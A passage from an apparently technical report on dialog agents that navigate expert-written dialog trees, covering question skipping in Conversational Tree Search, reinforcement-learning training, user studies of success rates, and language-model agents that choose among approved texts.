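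Masks that copy the tree's links also block the shortcut. After the opening question, they allow only "Which medicine?" and the general answers about doses and side effects. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the answer the patient needs, 0.06 to "Which medicine?", 0.01 to each of the two general answers and 0.02 to everything else. The mask removes the right answer, and renormalization raises "Which medicine?" to 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75.

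The agent also has only one action at each node, which is to show the node's text, so it can't get past the questions about the medicine and the hours without asking the patient both.

Whether a question is necessary depends on what the user has already said. A patient who types only "I missed a dose" needs both questions, so deleting them wouldn't help.

### Can a masked agent skip questions?

Shukla and colleagues report that their converted agent could handle unexpected moves between nodes, but they don't say whether any of these moves skipped a question, so their report doesn't necessarily contradict the criticism. In the example they print, the agent matches an unfamiliar reply to one of the options at the current node, so it doesn't skip anything.

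An expert could teach the agent to skip the question by correcting the patient's conversation, replacing "Which medicine?" with the right answer. Someone would also have to loosen the mask to allow this answer whenever the agent has recorded medicine A and fewer than 12 hours. Both changes are necessary because the mask would otherwise still block the answer, and the network would have no example of giving it so early without the correction.

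The number of cases doubles with each question after the opening one, though. If a path has k such questions, the user's first message may already answer any of 2ᵏ combinations of them, including none. The converter's dialogs cover only the case in which it answers none. The missed-dose tree has only 4 combinations, but longer trees have more. The network may generalize from a few taught examples to the rest, but the expert would have to test whether it does. A converter could generate the shortened dialogs itself, but Shukla and colleagues describe no such step.

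Rules about recorded facts avoid this growth, because a programmer needs only one rule per question. In the restaurant experiments, Williams and colleagues used a mask that stopped the agent from asking for details it already had. Some commercial tools let agents skip such questions without programming. In a Microsoft training exercise for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, an agent extracts a detail from a user's request to check an order, then skips the question that asks for it.

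Such rules remove only questions that the user has already answered. A question can also be unnecessary because its answer makes no difference. For example, a clinic's tree might begin by asking whether the user is a patient or a carer. If both get the same text about side effects, a user who asks about side effects doesn't need this question. But the user hasn't answered it, so a rule about known details would leave it in place.

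Converted trees lack a general way to skip questions a user does not need, so the criticism is right in that sense. Masked agents can still skip particular questions if somebody supplies the rules or examples.

### What the extra questions cost

In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024), 22 people looked up travel rules using an agent that showed every node on its path. Their conversations averaged 13.3 turns, and 29 of 66 reached the right answer. Conversations with an agent that could skip nodes in the same tree averaged 7.4 turns, and 47 of 61 succeeded. Skipping may not explain the whole difference, because the second agent had also trained on this tree, whereas the first used a general program to match replies to links.

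Users didn't find the first agent's conversations too long, rating their length an average of 3.08 on a scale from 1 (much too short) to 5 (much too long). But most participants knew little about business travel, so the result may not apply to the experienced users that Väth and colleagues had in mind.

Extra questions may also make users think that the agent has ignored them. Eight of the 22 people who used the first agent thought it couldn't understand their input, compared with none of the 20 who used the skipping agent. *Towards Zero-Shot, Controllable Dialog Planning with LLMs* (Väth and Vu, 2024) reports a similar reaction in a pilot study with 12 users. They quickly became frustrated when the agent asked several questions at the start, because they thought it hadn't understood them.

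Each question also gives the agent another chance to misread a reply. If it follows the right link 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through ten questions without a mistake about 60% of the time.

### Separating showing from moving

Väth and colleagues' alternative is Conversational Tree Search (CTS), the task of leading a user through an expert's tree while asking only necessary questions. At each node v, the agent has two kinds of action:

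- ASK(v) shows the node's text to the user, whether or not the text is a question.
- SKIP(v, u) moves to a neighboring node u without showing the text at v.

The agent also uses SKIP to move on after showing a text, so a single SKIP doesn't necessarily mean the user missed anything.

Let V be the set of nodes, s the start and g the goal, which is the node that answers the user's question. The agent has to find a path p, a list of actions leading from s to g, that contains ASK(g) and makes the following number as small as possible:

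|{v ∈ V : ASK(v) ∈ p}|

The expression counts the different nodes whose text the user sees. The agent can move only along the expert's links, so it can't jump straight to an unrelated branch.

The agent has to infer the user's goal from their messages, so it needs to ask a question when those messages fit several goals. For example, "I missed a dose" fits four possible answers. Asking which medicine it was reduces these to two, and asking how many hours ago leaves one. "I missed medicine A, five hours ago" fits only one answer, so the agent can give it without asking anything.

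### Guided and free dialogs

Showing as few texts as possible doesn't suit everyone. Someone planning their first business trip may not know what to ask, and the skipped texts might contain background they need. Väth and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of dialog. In a guided dialog, the user has only a vague need, and the agent should lead them through the tree one node at a time. In a free dialog, the user has a concrete question, and the agent should ask only what it needs to find the right answer. The agent must infer from the user's wording which kind they want.

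The definition of a guided dialog changed between the two papers. In 2023, the user's goal changed at every turn and was always the node that their latest reply led to. In 2024, Väth and colleagues gave the user one goal for the whole conversation, which they considered more realistic. An agent that took four correct steps and then missed the answer on the fifth would score 80% under the old definition and zero under the new one.

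### Skip ratio and perceived length

The skip ratio measures how much of the tree an agent passes over. It is the number of times two SKIPs occur in a row, divided by the number of actions on the path. Two SKIPs in a row mean the agent has passed through a node without showing it. The skip ratio should be high in free dialogs and low in guided dialogs.

The table shows the best CTS path for three replies to the missed-dose agent's opening question. Each text count includes the opening question and the final answer.

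| User's reply | Texts shown by a strictly converted tree | Texts shown on the best CTS path | Skip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed medicine A, five hours ago" | 4 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| "I missed medicine A" | 4 | 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| "I missed a dose" | 4 | 4 | 0/7 = 0 |

On the first path, the agent takes five actions. It shows the opening question, skips three times and then shows the answer, so one SKIP directly follows another twice.

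A higher skip ratio isn't always better, even in a free dialog. The patient who types "I missed a dose" needs both questions, so the right ratio is 0. The highest possible ratio also rises with the depth of the answer, from 0.40 for an answer three links from the start to 9/12, or 0.75, for one ten links away. The ratio is therefore most useful for comparing agents on the same tree and goals, and only alongside the share of dialogs that reach the right answer.

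"Perceived length" has more than one meaning in this research. In the definition of CTS, it is the number of nodes shown to the user, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the table. In tests with people, it is their rating of the conversation's length on a scale from 1 to 5. Väth and Vu measure "dialog length", which they say also counts the user's turns. The conversation in the first row could therefore have a length of 2 or 3, depending on the paper, and the patient might also rate its length 3, meaning about right.

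### What skipping can leave out

The CTS objective penalizes every text except the goal. But experts also include questions for reasons other than finding the answer, such as obtaining consent or checking for an emergency. For instance, an agent that skipped the opening questions in NHS Pathways could miss a life-threatening illness.

When an agent skips a question with several possible answers, it also chooses an answer for the user. Väth and colleagues show a conversation in which a simulated user asks whether they have to do anything before traveling. The agent asks whether the trip is outside the city where they work, then skips the question "Do you have written permission from your supervisor?" and tells the user that they must get permission. This advice is useful to someone without permission and harmless to someone who has it. But the agent followed the "no" link without an answer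 from the user. If it had followed the "yes" link, a user without permission might never have learned that they needed it.

Väth and Vu's agent can skip a safeguard even when it finds the right answer. It uses a language model to identify the nodes that might answer a user's concrete question, and asks for clarification only where the paths to those nodes separate. Suppose a clinic's tree asks for consent to store health data, and users can reach the medical answers only by saying "yes". The agent would skip the consent question because the paths don't separate there. It also skips questions that only store a value, and goes back to ask them only if a later text has a slot for that value, so a clinic that needs the value only for its legal records might never get it.

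Sometimes a user only seems to have answered a question already. In *Rasa Not understanding Greetings*, a thread on the forum of the agent-building company Rasa, a developer describes an agent that sometimes mistook a greeting such as "hello" for the user's name. In the missed-dose agent, a similar mistake could be dangerous. If a patient typed "I forgot my 5 o'clock tablet of A" and the agent recorded the dose as 5 hours late, it might advise taking the tablet when the patient was 14 hours late. If the agent had asked how many hours late the dose was, the patient could have given the right number.

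### Mandatory nodes

Experts could mark the nodes of important questions as mandatory, so that the agent must ask the question at every marked node it visits. An action mask can enforce this by forbidding every SKIP at a marked node until the agent has shown that node's text.

The expert would still have to place the mandatory question so that every path to a protected answer passes through it, because a CTS agent can't jump over a node but may be able to take another path around it. The user's reply must also determine which link the agent follows. The definition of CTS doesn't require this, so an agent could ask for consent, receive a "no" and continue along the link for "yes".

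None of the three papers by Väth and colleagues describes mandatory nodes, but commercial tools have a similar feature. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets authors choose, for each question, whether the agent may skip it when it already has a value or must ask every time. Rasa's agents normally skip a question if they already have the answer, but authors can make them ask anyway by turning on "Ask before filling". In another forum thread, *Confirmation step was skipped*, a developer reported that a money transfer agent didn't always ask for final confirmation. Someone recommended this setting, and the developer replied that it worked.

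Asking every time doesn't guarantee a valid answer. By default, a Copilot Studio agent repeats a question up to twice and then hands the user over to a person. But the author can instead have it fill in a default value and continue, which would defeat the purpose of a safety question. Authors can also let users switch to another topic without answering, so they would need to turn this option off for safety questions.

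Mandatory nodes also bring back some unneeded questions, and marking every node as mandatory would restore the plain tree. For facts such as the medicine and the number of hours, the expert could write a confirmation instead: "You missed medicine [medicine] about [hours] hours ago. Is that right?" The patient could then correct a misreading by answering one question instead of two.

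## How can an agent learn to skip parts of a dialog tree?

An agent can learn when to skip by holding a very large number of practice conversations with a simulated user and collecting rewards. Väth and colleagues trained the first Conversational Tree Search (CTS) agent this way in 2023 and revised it in 2024. Agents that use large language models have since outperformed both versions, but later experiments used the same simulator, dialog trees and test questions.

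### The simulated user

The user simulator is a set of rules that works with any dialog tree. Half of its dialogs are free, starting from a concrete question, and half are guided, starting from a vague need. In a free dialog, the simulator takes four steps:

1. It picks a random node as the user's goal, from among the nodes that have at least one user question attached.
2. It sends the agent one of these questions as the user's first message.
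3. It finds a path from the opening node to the goal and stores the answers along that path.
4. When the agent asks a question on the path, the simulator replies with a paraphrase of the stored answer. When the agent asks a question from elsewhere in the tree, it replies at random.

In the missed-dose tree, the goal might be "Take the missed dose of A now". The simulated patient might open with "Can I still take A if I'm a few hours late?" and would answer "Under 12" if the agent asked about the hours. The dialog ends when the agent shows the goal, when it shows the same node for the third time (to represent a user losing patience), or after 50 turns.

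People have to supply the wording. For REIMBURSE, the German travel-reimbursement data, subject experts drew a tree with 123 nodes and up to 32 levels. Of these nodes, 79 give information, 23 ask a question with fixed answers, and the rest store a value, such as the length of a trip, or choose a branch automatically. Väth and colleagues collected 452 user questions and 408 paraphrases of answers. Some came from two pilot studies, and two annotators wrote the rest.

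Simulated users can give odd answers. In a sample dialog from Väth and colleagues, the agent asks how long a research semester will last, the simulated user answers "2916 seconds", and the dialog continues for more than 30 turns. More seriously, the agent never learns from simulated dialogs, like those generated for converted trees, that sometimes no text fits.

### What the agent earns and loses

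The 2023 agent received these rewards:

| Dialog | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Each turn | −1 |
| Free | Asking a question that is not on the path to the goal | −4 |
| Free | Showing the goal | 4 × depth of the tree |
| Guided | Showing a node right after moving to it | +2 |
| Guided | Following the correct link after showing a node | +3 |

For the travel tree, the agent earns 128 points (4 × 32) for showing the goal. In guided dialogs, an agent that skips twice in a row misses the reward for showing the node in between, so it learns to lead the user one node at a time.

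An unneeded question on the path to the goal loses the agent only the 1 point for an extra turn, not the penalty of 4. If we ignore the slight discount on later rewards, asking is therefore worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of reaching the goal by more than 1/128, or about 0.8 percentage points. The missed-dose tree has only four levels, so its goal would earn 16 points, and a question would have to raise the chance by more than 1/16, or about 6 percentage points. The same rules thus make an agent more cautious in a deep tree than in a shallow one, whether or not mistakes are more harmful there.

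The rewards also don't depend on how harmful a wrong answer is. Williams's message agent lost twice as many points for a wrong deletion as for a wrong save, but the CTS rewards are the same for wrong advice about a missed dose as for a wrong text about side effects. A clinic could add a penalty for each dangerous text, but somebody would have to decide how large each penalty should be.

### Scoring one action at a time

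Like Williams's voice dialer, the CTS agent estimates a value Q for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. Neural networks for this task usually take in a description of the situation and have one output for each action. The third output might then stand for the third link from the current node, regardless of what the expert wrote on that link. The designer must also fix the number of outputs in advance, even though some nodes in the travel tree have one link and others have up to 14.

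Väth and colleagues built a network that takes in the situation s and one possible action a, and returns a single number, Q(s, a). At "Which medicine?", for example, the agent would run the network three times, once for showing the question, once for following the link labeled "A", and once for following the link labeled "B". It would then compare the three numbers. The computer can process all three runs in one batch, so this takes about as long as a single run of a conventional network.

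With this design, a node can have any number of links, and the network can use the text on each one. It also receives the current node's text and position, the user's first and latest messages, the dialog so far, and any stored values. One part of the network estimates V(s), the value of the situation regardless of the next action, another estimates A(s, a), the advantage of a particular action, and the network combines them into Q. Väth and colleagues found that keeping V separate from the action inputs made the values more stable. A more conventional network from the same family reached the goal in only 31.87% of test dialogs.

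The network has an extra output that predicts whether the user wants a free or a guided dialog. Training it on both tasks at once worked better than using a separate program for the prediction.

The agent chose a random action 60% of the time early in training, and this share gradually fell to zero over 1.5 million turns. Random choices seldom reach a goal 20 links away, so at first the agent would almost never receive the largest reward. The training program therefore rewrites some free dialogs after they end. It goes back through the dialog to find a node with a user question attached, and replaces the user's first message with that question. Suppose a simulated patient asked about side effects and the agent wrongly ended at "Call the clinic before you take any more B". The program could change the patient's first message to a question about a late dose of B, which would turn the failure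 into a successful example.

### Results on the travel data

Väth and colleagues compared the trained agents with a baseline that combined the two older designs. A classifier labeled the user's first message as concrete or vague. For a concrete question, the baseline immediately showed the text that matched it most closely, as a question-and-answer list would. For a vague one, it led the user through every node on the path, as a hand-built tree would.

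In one test, the researchers added noise to the user's messages, which the agent handles as lists of numbers. The noise randomly shifted these numbers by about 10% of their size. In another, they trained the agents on one part of the collected questions and answers and tested them on wording from the other part. They built one agent with a model that measures how similar sentences are, and another with RoBERTa, a general language model. Each test used 500 simulated dialogs.

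| Test | Agent | Guided dialogs | Free dialogs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% noise | Baseline | 64.71% | 22.84% | 43.10% |
| 10% noise | Trained, sentence model | 84.77% | 72.00% | 77.16% |
| 10% noise | Trained, RoBERTa | 75.12% | 74.20% | 74.40% |
| Unseen wording | Baseline | 65.52% | 20.38% | 42.05% |
| Unseen wording | Trained, sentence model | 74.76% | 54.38% | 62.54% |
| Unseen wording | Trained, RoBERTa | 57.10% | 66.78% | 62.58% |

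The test with noise favored the trained agents because they had practiced with the same noise, while the baseline matched texts with a ready-made program. Without noise, and with users who answered in the experts' exact words, the baseline succeeded in 99.35% of guided dialogs and 64.46% of free ones. Even then, picking the closest text gave the wrong answer to more than a third of concrete questions.

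The test with unseen wording is better evidence, and the advantage in that test came mostly from free dialogs. The RoBERTa agent did worse than the baseline in guided dialogs. Its combined success was about 23 points lower with unseen wording than the 85.81% it reached with wording from its training data. Noise hardly affected the agents until it was as large as the numbers representing the messages. Random noise was therefore a poor substitute for the variety of real language, and a clinic shouldn't take resistance to it as a sign that an agent will understand patients.

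Part of the decline came from the agents confusing the two kinds of dialog. They always recognized which kind the user wanted when the wording was familiar, but with unseen wording they sometimes chose the wrong kind and then usually kept to it for the whole conversation. A user who needed guidance might then miss several texts, while one with a concrete question might have to go through the tree node by node.

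The agents learned something about meaning. When a simulated user wrote that there had been an earthquake and asked whom to contact, the agent skipped straight to the emergency number, although its training data never mentioned earthquakes.

### Reading texts or memorizing positions

An agent that always trains on the same tree could succeed without understanding much of the text. It might learn, for instance, that people who send very short replies at a certain node usually want the second link. To find out, Väth and colleagues removed one kind of input at a time from the RoBERTa agent and tested it on unseen wording:

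| Input removed | Guided dialogs | Free dialogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.10% | 66.78% |
| Text on the links | 57.63% | 55.31% |
| Positions of the links | 46.70% | 66.79% |
| Text of the current node | 39.82% | 55.34% |
| Position of the current node | 54.98% | 55.40% |

In free dialogs, the agent used the text on the links. Its success fell by more than 11 percentage points without that text, but didn't change without the links' positions. The pattern was the opposite in guided dialogs, so the agent seems to have partly memorized which link a reply usually led to. Väth and colleagues suggest that memorizing was easier there because replies often had only one to three words, which give a language model little information. The text of the current node mattered in both kinds of dialog, while its position mattered mainly in free ones, where the agent has to reach a distant goal.

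With about 250 dialogs of each kind, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but gaps of 10 points or more probably aren't. The larger gaps suggest that if an expert inserted a new answer at the top of a list and kept using the old network, the agent might follow the wrong links in guided dialogs because all the other answers had moved.

### Training data generated from the tree

The 2023 method required hundreds of example questions and answers. In the 2024 follow-up, Väth and colleagues had language models write these examples from the texts in the tree. Users never saw the generated text, so the experts kept control of the wording.

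A simple prompt that asked for ten questions about each node produced long, unnatural questions. Asking for short ones helped, but they often covered only one part of the text and missed other things users might ask about. In the best method, the language model first wrote three short questions about the whole text. A second program then found names and other specific items in the text, and the language model wrote three questions about each. If this produced fewer than ten questions, the model added general ones until there were ten. For users' replies, the model wrote five paraphrases of each answer in the tree and five versions that used only keywords.

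The researchers also made the test stricter by giving each guided dialog a single goal. During training, they gave a large reward for reaching this goal and kept a small one for each correct step. They also replaced the language model and trained for longer. On an English translation of the travel data, the original agent succeeded in 55.28% of dialogs and the revised one in 73.86%. Several things changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped most.

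The revised agent treated the two kinds of user differently, showing an average of 2.95 texts in free dialogs and 13.56 in guided ones.

The researchers also built two new trees. DIAGNOSE is a medical tree made from Wikipedia articles about conditions with scalp and head symptoms. ONBOARD helps foreigners who are moving to a new city with matters such as residence permits and bank accounts. One of the language models that wrote the training data was based on Llama and small enough for a single graphics card, and the other was a version of ChatGPT. The table compares agents trained on their data with agents trained on questions and answers written by people:

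| Tree | Nodes | Levels | Human data | Llama-based data | ChatGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 123 | 32 | 73.86% | 69.44% | 68.41% |
| DIAGNOSE | 98 | 10 | 76.31% | 71.08% | 85.12% |
| ONBOARD | 88 | 15 | 73.61% | 63.38% | 70.72% |

All the tests used questions written by people, so the generated data had no advantage from resembling the test questions. Training on generated data worked well enough to be useful, and in the medical tree ChatGPT data gave better results than human data.

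Väth and colleagues conclude that the size of the language model made no significant difference, but the results for the two new trees make this doubtful. In DIAGNOSE, the ChatGPT data led to a success rate 14 points higher than the Llama-based data did. If the researchers tested each agent on 500 dialogs, as they did for the travel tree, the choice of test dialogs would be very unlikely to explain a gap that large, although differences between training runs could.

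The DIAGNOSE results also provide little evidence about medical safety. One test question is whether a sore tongue is a common symptom of anemia, and an agent succeeds if it shows the text about the symptoms of anemia. An agent can do this well without being good at diagnosing patients.

### The study with 44 people

Väth and colleagues then recruited 44 native English speakers online to test two travel dialog agents, one trained on human data and the other on generated data. Each person had three conversations with one agent, with an assigned goal for each: a vague one, a simple question, and a question whose answer depended on personal circumstances.

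| Training data | Success | Average turns | Rating of length (3 is about right) | Rating of the answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77.59% | 6.14 | 2.88 | 2.93 |
| Generated | 72.73% | 5.27 | 2.65 | 2.73 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the agents on any measure, and concluded that developers could use generated data with negligible loss. But a nonsignificant result means only that chance could easily have produced a gap like the one observed. There could still be a real difference, which a small study is especially likely to miss.

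The success rates are consistent with 45 of 58 conversations and 48 of 66. With so few conversations, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favor of generated data to 20 points in favor of human data. The real range is probably wider, because each person contributed up to three conversations and these are not independent. The study is therefore compatible with no difference, but also with generated data causing 20 more failures in every 100 conversations, which would matter a great deal to a clinic.

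To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a drop in success rate they would accept, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Suppose a clinic would accept a drop of 5 percentage points. Even if both agents truly succeeded 75% of the time, a study would need nearly 1,200 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop.

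The same caution applies to the evidence for the simulator. Väth and colleagues suggest that it is a good proxy for real users because the agent trained on human data had similar success rates in simulation (73.86%) and with people (77.59%). But the rate with people comes from 58 conversations, a sample compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 88%.

### What users expect from a dialog agent

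People's expectations may also affect whether skipping helps. A mental model is a person's simplified idea of how a system works, such as "it only recognizes keywords". Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked people about their mental models before and after they used one of three travel agents: the trained CTS agent, the agent that showed every node, or one that answered each question with the text that matched it most closely.

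The results cover 63 people and 188 conversations. Participants rated eight statements about chatbots from 1 to 5, for example that a chatbot needs a very precise question or that it can give a personalized answer. They also described their expectations in their own words. Each person then had three conversations, again one with a vague goal, one with a simple question and one with a question that depended on personal circumstances.

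People had conflicting expectations of chatbots, so no single fixed style of conversation could have suited them all. Some said they would write to a chatbot as they would to a person, while others would type only key terms. Some expected generic information, while others expected the best options for their own case.

| Agent | Success, all goals | Success, personal questions | Usability (0 to 100) | Trust (1 to 5) |
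|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained CTS agent | 77.05% | 57.89% | 62.83 | 3.16 |
| Closest matching text | 57.38% | 25.00% | 57.73 | 2.83 |
| Every node on the path | 43.94% | 22.73% | 36.93 | 2.61 |

The CTS agent succeeded significantly more often than the other two. On a scale where 3 means the conversation length was about right, users rated the matching agent 2.28, or too short, and the CTS agent 2.92. After using the CTS agent, people were less convinced that a chatbot needs a precise question and more convinced that it can give a personalized answer.

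Two conversations with the CTS agent show how much a user's first message can matter. Both users wanted to know how to book a hotel. When one typed "Tell me how to book a hotel", the agent asked about the country and any private travel, then explained how to book. The other typed "book a trip" and got a guided dialog of 16 turns, with questions about permission and texts about forms and travel warnings. The dialog ended with rules for hotel bills and budgets but never explained how to book. The researchers counted both conversations as successes, although the second user rated the answer 2 out of 4. Their measure of success seems generous, at least for vague goals.

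Vanderlyn and colleagues also report that people's mental models significantly affected how well their conversations went. For example, people who expected a chatbot to ask several questions were less successful with the matching agent, which never asked any. The general idea is plausible, but the evidence for particular effects is weak. The researchers made 120 comparisons, testing 8 expectations against 5 outcomes for 3 agents. About 6 of these would be significant by chance, and they found 27. They also counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed with an expectation (a rating of 3) as holding it.

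The published version of the study, *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2025), required a rating of at least 4. It also replaced the trained CTS agent with one based on a language model. Only 8 of 96 comparisons were now significant, and chance alone would produce about 5. The two improvements in people's expectations also disappeared.

The usability score of the agent that showed every node rose from 36.93 to 58.43 between the two versions, although its design was the same. The published results for that agent come from 20 people who were somewhat more familiar with chatbots and business travel than the earlier 22. Because the score changed by more than 20 points between two such small groups, none of the ratings is very reliable. The difference in success was more consistent. The agent based on a language model succeeded in 80.65% of conversations,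 compared with 46.43% for the agent that showed every node.

### When a quarter of dialogs miss the right answer

In the study with 44 people, about a quarter of conversations never reached the right answer, although experts had approved every text the agents could show. An agent can still show an approved text to the wrong person, and skipping adds to this risk when the agent guesses the answer to a question instead of asking it.

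The harm depends on how a conversation fails. A patient who gets no answer can still call the clinic, but one who gets the wrong answer may act on it. The CTS studies count both as failures and don't report separate figures, so a clinic would need to measure each before using such an agent.

Designers can't rely on users to notice a wrong answer. Vanderlyn and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users trusted the three agents, even though one succeeded in 77% of conversations and another in 44%. They suggest that people who knew little about business travel rules found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. Patients asking about an unfamiliar medicine would often have the same difficulty. An expert could make mistakes easier to spot by stating in each answer the condition under which it applies.

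The results for personal questions are the most worrying for medicine, since questions about missed doses are nearly always personal. The CTS agent did more than twice as well on personal questions as either of the other agents, but it still failed about 42% of the time.

A plain tree would not necessarily be safer, because the agent that showed every node had the same approved texts and failed in more than half of its conversations. The trained agent was a clear improvement on both older designs for a travel office, but a clinic would need a much lower failure rate, or a nurse to check the answers that could cause harm.

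### The cost of retraining

The trained agents were also slow to update. According to Väth and Vu, developers had to train a new agent whenever the tree changed, even by one node, and training one for the travel tree took up to seven days on a graphics processor. Vanderlyn and colleagues report about 840 hours (35 days) of computing for training and finding good settings.

An expert who draws a tree and tests it would have to wait days to see the effect of each correction. Väth and Vu point out that such delays could be unacceptable when a new law takes effect. A clinic that learned of a new risk from a medicine would have the same problem. It could withdraw the affected texts at once, but the agent would have no answer for patients who needed them until retraining finished.

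## Can a large language model navigate the expert's structure instead?

A large language model can navigate an expert's dialog tree without being trained on the tree or on examples of the task. Väth and Vu built such an agent, which they call zero-shot, for Conversational Tree Search (CTS) because the trained CTS agents needed days of retraining after every edit. In the March 2025 version, the language model chooses among the expert's nodes and links, and ordinary code moves through the tree and displays the texts.

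### Searching and pruning the tree

The agent handles a conversation in seven steps:

1. It shows the opening text, and the user replies.
2. The language model classifies the reply. If it is a question, command or request, the agent starts a free dialog, and otherwise a guided one.
3. In a guided dialog, the agent shows the text at every node. When the text is a question, the language model receives the user's reply and a numbered list of the answers on the links, and returns the number of the closest answer. The program follows that link.
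4. In a free dialog, a small search model compares the user's question with every text in the tree and keeps the 15 most similar nodes.
5. The language model prunes these nodes. It rates each text as irrelevant (0), partly related (1) or relevant (2), writes a reason, and drops the irrelevant ones.
6. The program works out the paths to the remaining nodes. It moves along the longest stretch that all of them share, without showing anything on the way, and then shows the text at the end of that stretch. This is either an answer or a question where the paths separate.
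7. If it is a question, the language model matches the user's reply to a link, as in a guided dialog. The program follows the link and repeats step 6 with the remaining candidates.

Suppose a patient asks the missed-dose agent, "What should I do about a missed tablet of A?" Pruning might leave two nodes, "Take the missed dose of A now" and "Leave out the missed dose of A". The paths to these nodes split only after "How many hours late?", so the agent skips "Which medicine?" and asks how many hours late the dose is.

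The program uses the language model's output to look up a node or a link but never displays that output, so the patient sees only the expert's texts. If the model invented a dose in one of its reasons, the patient wouldn't read it, but it could still lead the model to keep the wrong node.

The expert can edit the tree without retraining the agent, because the agent reads the tree again in each conversation. Once a clinic changes a text, the search and the prompts use the new version. The clinic would still have to test the change, since a new text and an old one may both match the same questions.

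### Questions the agent still asks unnecessarily

The pruning prompt includes the texts of the nodes but not the answers on the links that lead to them. In the missed-dose tree, for example, the text "Take the missed dose of A now" doesn't mention the 12-hour limit. If a patient writes "I missed medicine A, five hours ago", the language model can't determine from the texts which of the two nodes applies. If it keeps both, the agent asks for the hours again. If it keeps only one, the choice is a guess. The expert could avoid the problem by writing the condition into the node's text: "If you are less than 12 hours late, take the missed dose of A now."

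A conversation from Väth and Vu's user study contains a similar unnecessary question. The user wanted to book a seat "on the train" and asked about a refund. The agent found possible answers about trains and planes, so it asked which type of transportation the user wanted, and the user typed "Train". The program asks a question wherever the paths to possible answers split, without checking whether an earlier message already answers it. The user rated the answer 2 out of 4.

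### What each answer costs

In a free dialog, the agent calls the language model twice before it shows anything, once to classify the message and once to prune. Each clarifying question adds another call. A guided dialog takes one call to classify the first message and about one for each reply.

Pruning is the slow part. Väth and Vu tested it with Gemma-2, a small open model, on one graphics processor, using questions about the travel tree:

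| Pruning step | Right nodes kept | Nodes kept per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 2.37 | 17.84 |
| Without written reasons | 80% | 2.26 | 6.66 |
| Without examples in the prompt | 35% | 0.91 | 25.85 |
| Without the search for 15 nodes | 78% | 2.66 | 33.61 |

The examples made the largest difference. They concern the weather in Singapore, so an expert wouldn't have to write new ones for each tree. Väth and Vu chose the complete version and consider it fast enough for live use, but 18 seconds is a long wait in a chat. Leaving out the reasons would save 11 seconds but lose 4 percentage points. That loss is more serious than it looks, because if the model prunes the right node, nothing steers the agent toward it.

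Numbers caused some of the pruning errors. One test question asked about the allowance for a nine-hour trip. The model kept only the text for trips of less than 8 hours, which grants no allowance, and dropped the text for trips of 8 to 14 hours, which grants €6. In a medical tree, the same error could lead the model to select advice for the wrong number of hours.

### Success against the trained agent

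Väth and Vu ran 500 simulated dialogs for each tree with Gemma-2 and with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI:

| Tree | Trained agent | Gemma-2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 73.86% | 77.00% | 84.20% |
| DIAGNOSE (medical) | 76.31% | 94.60% | 98.80% |
| ONBOARD (moving to a new city) | 73.61% | 95.00% | 96.00% |

The language model did better on every tree, but its lead on the medical tree was smaller than the table suggests. For that tree, the table compares it with an agent trained on questions written by people. An agent trained on questions written by ChatGPT had already reached 85.12%, so GPT-4o-mini's lead over the best trained agent was about 14 points instead of 22.

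The evidence from human users is weaker. In a study with 24 participants, the agent with GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 59 of 68 conversations (86.76%), compared with 47 of 61 (77.05%) for the trained agent in a parallel study. Väth and Vu report this difference as statistically significant, but a standard test on these counts gives a p value of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

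Conversations with the new agent were also longer, averaging 10.24 turns instead of 7.38, though users didn't rate them as longer. The main arguments for the language model are therefore the simulation results and the fact that it doesn't need retraining. About one conversation in eight still didn't reach the right answer.

### Approved sentences, flexible steps

Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, also fix the wording but let the model decide more of the order. Their agent makes debt-collection calls in Thailand, where collectors may not legally reveal a debt to anyone but the debtor. The language model can speak only by choosing numbered sentences from a catalogue approved by the creditor. In the largest procedure, the catalogue has 57 entries. A program fills the slots from its own records. The catalogue is a modern version of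 the Hybrid Code Network's list of action templates.

Each creditor has its own procedure, and the researchers wanted one small model to follow procedures it had never seen. They trained it on 2,506 generated conversations from 297 procedures. In every conversation they shuffled and renumbered the catalogue of sentences, so the model had to read the sentences instead of memorizing their numbers.

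On four new procedures, the model completed 15 of 43 scenarios without an error before training and 40 after. An untrained model three times as large completed 37, so training may matter less for a service that can run a larger model. The callers followed fixed scripts, and the researchers have not shown how the agent handles real debtors.

The program enforces some conditions. For example, it can refuse to read an account until the person on the phone has confirmed their name. But in the largest procedure, only 8 of the 35 additional rules are in a form that a program can check. The other 27 are sentences in the prompt, which the model might not follow.

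### Fixed steps, flexible wording

In *FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent guides users through flowcharts, such as one for finding an electrical fault in a car. The flowchart fixes the steps, while the language model interprets each message and puts the node's text into its own words. A separate tool stores the flowchart and makes every move. It can return a node's text, list the conditions on the outgoing links, follow one of those links, and check whether the conversation has reached an end. The model therefore can't jump to a node that has no link from the current one.

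FloCA skips questions the user has already answered. It starts at the opening node and compares the first message with the conditions on each link. If one fits, it moves to the next node without replying and checks again. It stops at the first question the message doesn't answer. With the missed-dose tree, the message "I missed medicine A, five hours ago" could take it straight to the right advice.

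The agent can also handle some questions from outside the flowchart. If a user doesn't know how to check for a short circuit, the agent looks up an answer in a separate list, stays at the same node and repeats its question.

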